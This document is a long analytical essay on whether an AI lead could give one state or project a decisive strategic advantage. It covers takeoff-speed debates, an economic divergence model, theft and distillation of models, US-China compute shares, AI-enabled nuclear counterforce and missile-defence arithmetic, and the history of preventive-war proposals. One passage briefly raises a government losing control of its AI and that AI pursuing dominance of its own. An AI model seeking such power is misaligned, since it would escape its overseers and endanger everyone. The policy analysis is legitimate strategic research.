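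No country got thirty years ahead of all the others during the Industrial Revolution, so Kokotajlo has to explain how an AI project could gain an equivalent lead. A common objection is that the project would need to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He answers with a simple model in which each project can use its own secret innovations as well as those that others publish.

Suppose the leading project makes 12 innovations a year and keeps them secret, while nine others make 10 each and publish them all. After three years, the leader has 306 innovations, 36 of its own and 270 published by the others, while each of the others has only the 270. The leader is ahead even though it made only about 12% of the innovations. If innovations also speed up research, its lead grows faster.

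While its lead grows, the leader must keep its secrets and pay its bills. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research does, because ordinary people would still be working in ordinary companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Kokotajlo also expects investors to tolerate losses for several years, as DeepMind's parent company was doing when he wrote.

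He sketches a future in which the leading companies, backed by vast private investment or nationalised, stop publishing, and leaks then cut the frontrunner's lead from a year to six months. He equates this six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But he assumes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, which makes six months equal to only 5 to 50 years. The lead reaches his thirty-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times as fast, a little above the middle of his assumed range.

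Christiano mainly objects to the idea that a project would hoard its technology. Companies sell access to their inventions because the revenue funds more inventions. A project that refused to sell would have less to spend on computers and staff than its ordinary competitors, and in a very fast-growing economy it would soon fall behind them. Investors rich enough to support it one year could be relatively poor three years later. If its technology were good enough for it to outgrow everyone without selling anything, it could also take over the world by selling products.

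The nine other projects might also trade among themselves and exclude the leader. In the example above, they would then share 270 innovations and the leader would have 36. Kokotajlo doubts that such a coalition could keep its secrets, because a coalition spanning much of the world would include many people who might leak or sell them. He also expects projects to form two or three blocs of similar strength, much as countries do, instead of one bloc against the leader. But that would be a balance of power, so this reply considerably weakens the case for a single winner.

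The disagreement is partly about what drives AI progress. If progress depends on a few brilliant people talking to one another, a secretive project can do well on little money. If it depends on computing power, energy and data, the project must keep buying them, which makes Christiano's argument stronger. A company can also sell access to an AI system over the internet while keeping its workings secret, as search engines do with their algorithms. A reader suggested this to Kokotajlo, who welcomed the idea.

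Governments change the argument further because they can tax. A state could let its AI companies trade freely, tax the resulting boom and spend the money on a secret project that used everything the companies published. The project's budget would grow with the economy even though the project sold nothing. Christiano didn't think it crazy that a major power might pull ahead of the others and eventually be able to win a war easily, and he expected that this would take less time as progress accelerated. The two therefore disagreed less about states than about companies.

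Kokotajlo later reviewed his own post and found an important flaw in one of its key arguments. He recommended leaving the post out of its forum's review of the best writing of 2019. He still believed that a slow takeoff could lead to a DSA, but he thought the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, that the more widely a takeoff is distributed, the more strongly it works against a DSA. The case in which both projects speed up on the same day shows how this can happen.

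### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also become dominant without a sudden breakthrough, by growing richer than all its rivals combined. Sytsma credits Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, with the argument that faster growth could give one country strategic dominance in practice through economic scale alone.

The time a country needs to reach a dominant share of world output depends heavily on how much faster it grows than the rest. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output. To produce nine tenths, it must grow 27-fold relative to everyone else. If its economy gains 3 per cent a year on the rest, this takes more than a century. If it gains 40 per cent a year, it takes about ten years.

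If AI makes growth accelerate, one country could pull far ahead of another that follows exactly the same path a year later. With steady exponential growth, the ratio between their outputs would stay constant. But if each country's output is inversely proportional to the time remaining before some date, and the follower's date is one year after the leader's, the leader is 10 per cent richer ten years before its date, twice as rich one year before, and 13 times as rich one month before. This growth would have to stop eventually, since no economy can become infinite.

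Sytsma's report examines when a lead would widen in this way and when rivals would catch up. It defines a decisive economic advantage (DEA) as an early lead that reinforces itself, so that the follower can't restore the balance within any relevant period, barring a large outside shock. The model has two blocs of countries and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption, and hardware.

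The core of the model is two equations. Let x be the leader's advantage in AI quality and z its advantage in deployment, both on a logarithmic scale. After the initial head start has faded, and while hardware is plentiful,

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

A negative λ means the gap shrinks by itself as the follower imitates the leader. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. When both λs are negative, the gaps still grow if βρ is greater than λₓλ_z.

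One of Sytsma's illustrations assumes that AI progress has stalled. Imitation erodes each gap at 25 per cent a year, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The follower catches up because βρ is 0.005, well below 0.0625. In another illustration, imitation erodes each gap at 20 per cent a year, but β and ρ are both 0.9, so equal gaps would grow at 70 per cent a year until hardware ran short. The leader in this case pulls away even though its technology spreads quickly and its AI never speeds up AI research.

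A shortage of hardware slows deployment, but it can also protect the leader. The leader earns more, invests the extra income in data centres, deploys more AI on them, learns from the experience and earns still more. A follower with the same knowledge may still be unable to afford the machines. A third route is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the model this makes λₓ positive, so a gap in quality widens by itself.

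Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. Of those runs, 96 per cent included an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for 80 of the other 82, and learning from deployment for two. A longer head start widened the gap when the blocs diverged but did not make divergence more likely. When capital moved quickly, extending the head start from three months to two years raised the share of 100-fold gaps from 46 to 62 per cent, but the follower caught up in roughly a fifth of the runs with either head start.

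The shares aren't probabilities, because Sytsma drew each number at random from a wide range. He also says that the strength of the links between learning and deployment has no empirical precedent. To set the maximum strength of the intelligence explosion, the report assumes that AI makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage stays with the leader. The gap in quality would then double in about 1.3 years, or in about 6.6 years if only a twentieth of the advantage stayed with the leader. Kokotajlo and Christiano were arguing about how much of the advantage leaks to rivals, and the model has to assume an amount.

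In Sytsma's results, a follower's chances depend heavily on whether there is an intelligence explosion. Sytsma tested what would happen if the follower tried to restrict the leader's technology and hardware once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent with one. A short article by Sytsma, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without. A follower would usually have years to respond, though the fastest explosions took only about three years.

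Neither time is a forecast of when a DSA would arrive. The model leaves out alliances and assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that its owners keep control of it. It also measures income, which a country must still turn into weapons or influence, and a much poorer rival might deter attack with nuclear weapons. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how AGI could reduce the power of the United States or China as well as increase it. Building the best model might matter less to either country than using it well. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief warns that the United States could lead on benchmarks and chips but lose the larger contest to spread AI safely through the world economy.

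### How leads shrink

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that a small lead in AI may not be decisive, however advanced AI becomes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so the leader might have to get many levels ahead.

Diminishing returns make that harder. If each improvement takes more computing power and data than the last, the leader needs more of both than the follower to advance by the same amount. The follower can also train its own system on answers from the leader's system, a technique known as distillation. Selling access over the internet hides the model's internal workings but not its answers, so Kokotajlo's project might leak some of its advantage to every customer.

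Better AI might find more efficient ways to train AI and so escape the diminishing returns. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard this as an open question. It is probably the most important question for the size of a future lead, because an intelligence explosion can happen only if each improvement helps with the next one enough to offset the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

Theft is a more direct way to catch up. A trained model consists of numerical weights stored in files, so anyone who copies the files has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025, observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes would raise them to level four or five.

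A thief who steals a model still needs hardware to run it and people able to improve it, and gets only the version that existed on the day of the theft. A copy that is two months old is behind by a factor of 1.4 if capability doubles every four months, and by a factor of 4 if it doubles every month. Theft would therefore limit a lead much more in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, unless the thief could steal repeatedly.

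Military power also depends on physical things, including large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a country could quickly turn progress in AI into military dominance, based on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring military advantages, but thinks that they are easy to overstate and that the benefit of getting AGI first is smaller than it looks.

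An intelligence explosion might overcome several of these obstacles by producing a huge lead before rivals could copy or steal anything. But it would leave less time to make the AI safe, and a government that lost control of its AI wouldn't have a DSA. The risk of losing control is a reason for a government to value a lead less when deciding whether to race, although its rivals would be no better off if the AI then pursued a DSA of its own.

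Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the discount in a table of payoffs. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in their table, a country whose rival races gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. Racing is therefore never worse than restraint and sometimes better, so doubts about the prize remove the incentive to race only if they lower its value below that of mutual restraint.

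### The United States and China

The most visible American advantage is in hardware. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent. GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models, and cluster performance reflects how effectively large groups of them work together.

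Converting the five-to-one ratio into a lead in months requires knowing how fast China is building. If China's capacity doubled every year, it would reach the American level of May 2025 in about 2.3 years. If it doubled every six months, it would get there in a little over one year. American capacity would also have grown by then, so the ratio could stay the same or widen even as China passed earlier American levels. CFR adds that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, although the United States attracts the most talented.

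Chinese companies have sometimes built capable models with less hardware. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost, despite American controls on exports of advanced chips. Sytsma accepts this as evidence that followers can close a gap in capability. But it doesn't show that they can also close the gaps in deployment and infrastructure, which in his model can keep one bloc ahead even when both have equally good AI.

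Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues that policy will decide the length of the lead. Financial Express' *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028* describes two scenarios that the company published in May 2026. In the first, the United States and its allies could keep a lead of one to two years over Chinese companies by tightening export rules, stopping chip smuggling and adopting AI quickly. In the second, weak enforcement and access to computers abroad help China stay close to the frontier. Anthropic also accuses Chinese companies of using distillation to build cheaper models with similar abilities.

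These scenarios come from a company with a commercial interest in the outcome and don't measure the present gap, but they show how much the pace of progress matters. A lead of one to two years amounts to a factor of 4 to 16 at one doubling every six months, and a factor of 4,096 to nearly 17 million at one doubling a month. Shortages of chips, electricity or new ideas would probably slow the leader long before its lead reached the upper figure, allowing the follower to gain on it.

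Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* is sceptical of the belief that the United States can "lock in" its position through chip design, cloud computing and frontier research. It calls hubris the defining feature of that belief, and says the belief took hold in Washington well before Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. Britain tried to protect its lead during the Industrial Revolution by banning technology exports, but Kokotajlo notes that spies and entrepreneurs carried the blueprints out anyway. He thinks an AI project could keep secrets better than a whole economy could. That may be true of the project's methods, but a country that wants the economic benefits of AI has to give millions of users access to its models.

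A national lead can also be larger than any single project's lead over its nearest competitor. Several American companies compete, and none controls all of the country's 75 per cent share of computing performance. America could be a year ahead of China while its leading company was only weeks ahead of the next. But if a government merged the companies' research and hardware into one secret project, whoever controlled that project would hold the national lead.

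## Could an AI lead overcome nuclear retaliation?

A government that concentrated a large national AI lead in one secret project would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons. Fearon points out that North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 2 per cent of China's, and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy puts the combined American and South Korean economic advantage over North Korea at a thousandfold. That advantage has given the two countries very little influence over the matters North Korea cares about most. If AI made the United States richer still, it would add to an advantage that already doesn't help much.

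A leader seeking a DSA over such a state must first make retaliation tolerable. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official and Winter-Levy's co-author, lists three ways to do this: destroy the weapons before launch, cut the links that carry the order to fire, or shoot the missiles down in flight. An attack on a rival's means of retaliation, rather than its cities, is a counterforce strike. Strategists call one that destroys the entire arsenal a "splendid first strike".

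### The price of a disarming strike

Pimpale argues that AI could make a successful counterforce strike possible. He lists six things that an attacker would have to achieve at once:

- prevent launch on warning, in which the victim fires before the first warhead lands
- find and destroy the submarines at sea
- find and destroy the missile launchers that move around by road
- destroy every hardened silo, which takes almost a direct hit
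- intercept the missiles that survive
- overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all

He thinks none of these requirements is physically impossible to meet. They have protected nuclear states because meeting them all on the necessary scale costs too much.

His argument therefore depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends on weapons. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. A country that spends $1 billion on missiles forces its rival to spend $10 billion on defence, so the rival is better off not trying. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the rival needs only $100 million, and adding missiles becomes the losing strategy.

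That is a hundredfold fall in price. Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by an order of magnitude by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million and the ratio to one to one. In his longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he writes of "orders of magnitude", and the example needs two. He extrapolated the date from recent progress in AI. His forecast requires AI that can do most of the engineering and office work, but not superintelligence or better robots.

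He supports the estimate of savings with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, legal work and sales take another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on producing and launching what they sell, including materials, factory work and more engineering. If AI did all the research and office work for free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by about half to two thirds. For total costs to fall tenfold, production costs would also have to fall by two thirds to four fifths.

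Pimpale expects AI to lower production costs because much of the price of a bought-in component pays for engineering. A star tracker, the camera a satellite uses to determine its orientation, can cost over $100,000 and contain parts worth a few thousand. He thinks the prices of military products should fall even further, since they also cover a lot of paperwork and the wages of people with security clearances. But engineering adds so much to the price of a star tracker partly because companies make so few of them. A country that ordered tens of thousands of interceptors would spread the design cost over many units even without AI, so AI would save less on each one.

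In the longer essay, Pimpale envisions about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each or $10 billion at $100,000 each. For comparison, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that Americans were discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

Cheap engineering would also help with the other requirements. Large constellations of radar satellites could search for submarines and mobile launchers, and underwater drones could follow the submarines. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which he considers within the range of wars that countries are willing to start. That estimate assumes the attack works, and a leader would also have to consider the toll if it failed.

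### Why the weapons may survive anyway

Winter-Levy and Lalwani make the opposing case in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The end of mutual assured destruction?*, and in their 80,000 Hours interview. They accept that AI could help an attacker with nearly every part of the problem, but they doubt that this help would make a strike safe enough for any leader to risk, given the harm that even a small surviving fraction of the arsenal could do.

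Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar and most other signals, the search area runs to tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Winter-Levy's most plausible scenario for finding them with AI resembles Pimpale's, in which satellites and underwater drones feed their data into one system. But he thinks this would take an enormous number of drones, and that most drones have little endurance. The submarines' owner could also jam the sensors or deploy decoys. He cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could ruin the attack.

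From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says that although the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, the Americans never got close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet force at once.

AI is more promising for finding mobile missile launchers on land, because intelligence agencies already collect more images and signals than their analysts can read. Software that recognised launchers in this data could greatly shrink the area an attacker had to search and bombard. The defender could respond by covering launchers with camouflage netting, deploying decoys and moving the launchers more often, none of which needs advanced AI.

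Cutting the links between leaders and their weapons might not prevent retaliation either. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire back if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union had Perimeter, a system designed to launch retaliation automatically if the national leadership was dead. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit, even if the attacker knew their exact location. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are least sure about cyberattack, which could plausibly delay a response. But an attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network without seeming to start a nuclear war, and a simulation would only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a highly secret system.

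### Wonder weapons

Pimpale's argument relies on known technologies becoming cheap. Others worry that advanced AI would invent something new. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) called this a "wonder weapon". His example is an AI so good at finding flaws in enemy networks that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. The enemy could still retaliate with nuclear weapons unless the attack also disabled the systems that control them.

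Goldstein and Salib (2025) report in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. They think he could be right but are unsure. The bomb is 1940s technology, and the weapons aren't on a network that anyone could hack directly, though the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable. They think the most common mistake about AI is to underestimate it, and the second most common is to assume it could do anything.

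Fearon argues that even a superintelligence could not predict a coin toss made in private, so it could not anticipate an attack route that a general had chosen at random. It also could not reliably forecast a complicated event that had never happened before, because it would have no data to check the forecast against. A perfect shield against missiles would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon concludes that only something like near-universal mind control could guarantee a successful defence, and that a country whose enemy had that power would face more serious problems than the state of its arsenal.

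Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes the stronger claim that combining the sensor data for a splendid first strike may be computationally intractable, in which case no computer could do it, however intelligent its software. Winter-Levy is unsure whether to accept this claim. The weaker argument is enough for most purposes, because even if the problem can be solved in principle, a general might not be able to tell whether the AI has solved it.

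None of this rules out a weapon nobody has imagined, but someone would still have to build it and train an army to use it. Mitre observes that in military history, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. IAPS describes a sequence in which the leader first automates AI research, then uses its growing lead to hinder its rivals' AI and build an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage, with wonder weapons as a further possibility. If a wonder weapon requires an industrial advantage first, rivals may have some warning.

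### Would rivals see it coming?

Pimpale estimates in his longer essay that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to acquire the means for a disarming strike. He puts the present American lead over China at about seven months. If that lead stayed constant, then seven months into the project China would have AI as good as the Americans had at the start, and at least 17 months of construction would remain. The leader therefore needs a much longer lead at the start, or one that grows during the project.

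AI can speed up design, but people would still have to run experiments on real hardware, and beyond some point better AI wouldn't make those experiments any faster. Pimpale acknowledges this limit. It may be the strongest reason to doubt that a takeoff of a few weeks could let the leader disarm a rival a few weeks later.

Whether the rival notices depends on what the leader is doing. Winter-Levy distinguishes between building things, such as sensor networks and missile defences, and making better use of intelligence a country already collects. Satellites can detect a construction programme, but a leader could become much better at finding mobile launchers overnight, using old data and new software, without any outward sign. This could create a dangerous period in which the rival didn't know it needed to move its launchers differently.

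However, Pimpale regards missile defence as the part that makes the scheme viable, because even a well-executed strike would probably miss some weapons. Missile defence is also among the hardest parts to hide. The secret improvements might let a leader destroy more of a rival's arsenal, but the leader would still need missile defences to survive retaliation with the remaining weapons.

A leader could instead build everything openly and hope that its rival would give in without a fight. Pimpale sees advantages in this, since nobody would have to die and espionage would do less harm. But building openly would also give the rival years to respond, and he concedes that the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier to maintain than a defence against it.

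### Could the follower respond cheaply?

The follower could respond by building more missiles, submarines and launchers. Pimpale thinks this would work for a while and then become unaffordable, because the leader's AI would make each countermeasure cheaper than the weapon it defeated. But that depends on what the follower builds. Suppose a missile costs $1 million, an interceptor costs $100,000, and a decoy that the defence can't tell from a warhead costs $10,000. The leader would again have to spend ten dollars for every dollar the follower spent on decoys. Cheap interceptors therefore give the leader a cost advantage only if it can also recognise decoys. AI might learn to do that, but the follower would control much of the evidence it learned from and could disguise its decoys during tests.

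Pimpale's example also assumes that the follower's costs stay the same. A follower with equally good AI a year later could make its own missiles more cheaply, and at $100,000 each they would cost the same as the interceptors. The leader would keep its advantage only until the follower had the AI and could use it in factories. China might catch up this way. Russia has a much weaker AI industry, and Pimpale expects its military to depend on openly available models several years behind the best. Russia could be more exposed than China to such an attack even though it has many more warheads.

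The legal obstacles to a build-up have weakened. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, notes that New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. He adds that the United States, Russia and China are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, and says the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with either rival on nuclear matters since the treaty expired.

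A state that is behind in AI might preserve its deterrent in ways that leave everyone less safe, for example by letting lower-ranking officers order a launch. Horowitz (2026) thinks that the more confident states are in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. If he is right, a leading state's attempt to overcome its rivals' deterrents could encourage them to use AI in these ways just when mistakes would do the most harm.

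### How certain must the attacker be?

Much of the disagreement comes down to the few missiles that survive. Suppose a country has 300 missiles with one warhead each, and a first strike destroys 95 per cent of them, leaving 15. According to Pimpale's longer essay, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If the attacker had the same defences and each interceptor's success were independent of the others', the average results would be:

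| What the defence faces | Interceptors | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 missiles, with no first strike | 44 | 276 |
| The 15 surviving missiles | 44 | 1.5 |
| The 15 survivors, each with nine convincing decoys | 44 | 13 |
| The same survivors and decoys | 1,500 | 0.005 |

A defence that is nearly useless against a whole arsenal could thus stop most of the warheads that survived a first strike, but there would still be about a four-in-five chance that at least one got through. Decoys would make this small defence nearly useless again. With 1,500 interceptors, the attacker could fire ten at every warhead and decoy, and the chance of losing a city would fall to about one in 200. Pimpale's argument therefore depends heavily on a steep fall in the price of interceptors.

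The last row also depends most on the assumption that interceptors fail independently. If the rival has invented a decoy that fools every interceptor, or the same software fault affects them all, the tenth shot is no more likely to succeed than the first. The first strike could fail in a similar way if one mistaken belief about where the submarines are left several of them afloat. Nobody could discover such a fault in a full rehearsal, because only an actual war would test the whole operation.

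Lalwani asks 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling an American president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, and even if he did, he might not order an attack. Fearon doubts anyone could calculate a trustworthy probability of success for an operation with thousands of untested steps. An AI's confident estimate wouldn't solve this problem, because leaders would first need a reason to trust it.

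Nuclear strategists disagree about how much damage is unacceptable, which is a political question. The dominant academic view is that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal is almost worthless, because the remaining 10 per cent would devastate the attacker anyway. Supporters of "damage limitation", long US government policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They also think a country that could limit the damage would make more credible threats, even if it never attacked. On this view, the leading AI power might gain some bargaining power well before it could disarm any rival. Pimpale adds that a country already at war might accept the loss of a city or two.

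The cautious view has some historical support. Pimpale's longer essay describes a secret American study of 1983, which found that under generous assumptions the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* recounts that two leading scholars warned in 2006, and again seventeen years later, that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. No American president has acted on such an opportunity. That could reflect doubts about the odds, moral restraint or the lack of a good enough reason to fight, so it doesn't show what a government would do if it expected to lose its own deterrent next.

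### Dominance that leaves the weapons in place

An AI leader that couldn't disarm its nuclear rivals might still get its way on many issues. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and those that do can't credibly threaten to use them over every dispute. American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten the existence of the United States. Goldstein and Salib expect that an AI superpower could similarly win proxy wars despite its rivals' nuclear weapons, and might start more of them. If China won the AI race, the United States could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory, but not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

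How easily the leader could take territory would depend on how AI changed conventional warfare. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But once several countries have the technology, he expects it to favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing ground. Weisiger adds that opponents can destroy drones and other equipment or learn to jam them, so even a very intelligent army would need constant supplies. A leader that struck before others adapted might therefore make early gains, but attackers could find later wars harder to win than today's.

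Economic pressure, cyberattacks and propaganda have a poor record of forcing nuclear states to give way on vital interests. AI could make all three more effective, but Fearon considers it fanciful that an AI could quickly convince huge majorities of whatever its owner wanted. He expects more distrust and division instead. Weisiger thinks people who suspected AI propaganda might resist a foreign power more stubbornly, even when its messages were true.

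Researchers also disagree about what a successful disarming strike would achieve. Goldstein and Salib think the only remaining nuclear power could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world. Weisiger replies that nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons, and Winter-Levy points to the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Those defeats show that a country with superior technology can fail to impose its will when it limits the force it uses. They are weaker evidence about a government willing to threaten annihilation, which is the kind Goldstein and Salib have in mind.

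Cooperation on lesser matters could fail even while nuclear deterrence held. Suppose two nuclear powers have agreed not to attack each other's electricity grids, and each keeps the agreement because it fears an attack on its own grid. If one of them uses AI to make its grid almost invulnerable, the other can threaten only economic sanctions or nuclear war. A much richer country might ignore sanctions, and nobody is likely to believe a threat of nuclear war over a power cut. The first country could then break the agreement with little fear of punishment, even though it would be nowhere near a DSA.

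## Would rivals attack before the leader got there?

A state that expects to lose its power to punish a rival may use that power while it still can. In an AI race, the follower has the more obvious motive for such a preventive attack, because it can't trust the leader to stay generous. But a leader that expects its lead to disappear may be tempted too, as some Americans were during and just after their country's monopoly on the atomic bomb.

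### How strong the American monopoly was

The monopoly was weaker than it looked. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* lists these totals:

| Year | Weapons in the US stockpile | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, from an American environmental group, gives higher numbers, such as 110 for 1948, but shows the same steep rise. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, the government released its early figures only in 1993, so most people who argued in the 1940s about attacking the Soviet Union had little idea how few bombs there were. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled.

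American planners built their strategy around the atomic bomb. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a series of war plans in which bombers would hit Soviet industry as early as possible. The planners thought much more about winning a war than about deterring one. Since no defence could stop every bomber, they also saw a large advantage in striking first.

In 1949 a military committee estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but might unite the Soviet people and make them fight harder. The historian David Holloway notes that the committee did not expect such an attack to defeat the Soviet Union. Other studies warned that the Soviet army could easily overrun much of Western Europe.

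According to official figures, the United States didn't have seventy bombs until 1949, the year of the first Soviet test. By the time it could have carried out the attack, its nuclear monopoly was ending, and its own experts thought the attack would not win the war. This is fairly strong evidence that the United States had no DSA in those years, unless it could have kept bombing long enough to stop the Soviet programme while its own stockpile grew.

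### The advocates of preventive war

Pimpale writes that the idea of preventive war never got beyond a strategy exercise, but Gentile's account suggests that it got a little further. In December 1947, a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States revise its idea of aggression so that its forces could strike before an enemy did significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider this. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him and acknowledged that the decision was political. In a covering letter, Defense Secretary James Forrestal explained that the proposal would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack.

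The best-known public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the US nuclear monopoly had ended. In August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post.

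The timing makes some sense because the United States had almost 300 bombs in 1950, while the Soviet Union had only begun to build a stockpile. The American advantage was in some ways greater than it had been during the monopoly. But it would not last, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg called it a "wasting asset" in the title of his study of the period. An actor's temptation to attack can therefore peak after its rival has crossed the threshold that everyone was watching.

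### What Bertrand Russell proposed

Russell, who is often cited as an advocate of preventive war, mostly proposed threatening it. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly called for the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international controls, and expected the Soviets to give way. In a private letter of September 1945, Russell wrote that he "should not dream of advocating" an outright American attack.

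He became less hopeful in 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet opposition to the Baruch plan. That May he endorsed the threat again in a private letter, but added, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." Perkins regards this as his only clear endorsement of a threat he expected to fail.

Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that a conditional threat meant to prevent war shouldn't count as advocating preventive war. Perkins replied that he essentially agreed and didn't much mind what people called it. Russell denied in 1953 that he had supported a preventive atomic war, but when a BBC interviewer asked him about it in 1959, he answered, according to The Spectator (1996), "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He also told the interviewer that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to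 have the bluff called.

Whether such a threat makes sense depends heavily on how likely war is without it. Suppose that a war now would do 1 unit of harm, a war between two nuclear powers later would do 5, and either a Soviet surrender or a war now would remove the danger for good. If the later war has a 50 per cent chance of happening, the expected harm from doing nothing is 2.5, so the threat is worth making even if the Soviet Union is certain to refuse. If the later war has a 10 per cent chance, doing nothing causes only 0.5 units of harm on average, and the threat is worth making only if the chance of refusal is below one half.

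Russell thought war was likely sooner or later under any policy that didn't lead to world government or surrender. No such war followed. He couldn't have known that in 1946, but the case for preventive war usually depends on this kind of forecast, and people who fear a rival may believe it too readily.

### Why no attack came

Gentile gives two reasons why preventive war never became official policy. Officials couldn't agree on what would justify it, since neither hostile speeches nor possession of a bomb was clearly an act of war. And many Americans believed their country should never strike first. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." But Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into the 1940s, so the memoirs are an uncertain guide to what he thought at the time.

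American leaders also had good military reasons to hold back, at least until 1949. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered. But the government disowned Anderson when the stockpile was larger than ever, which suggests that a shortage of bombs wasn't the only obstacle.

The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. This time it had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. It still didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

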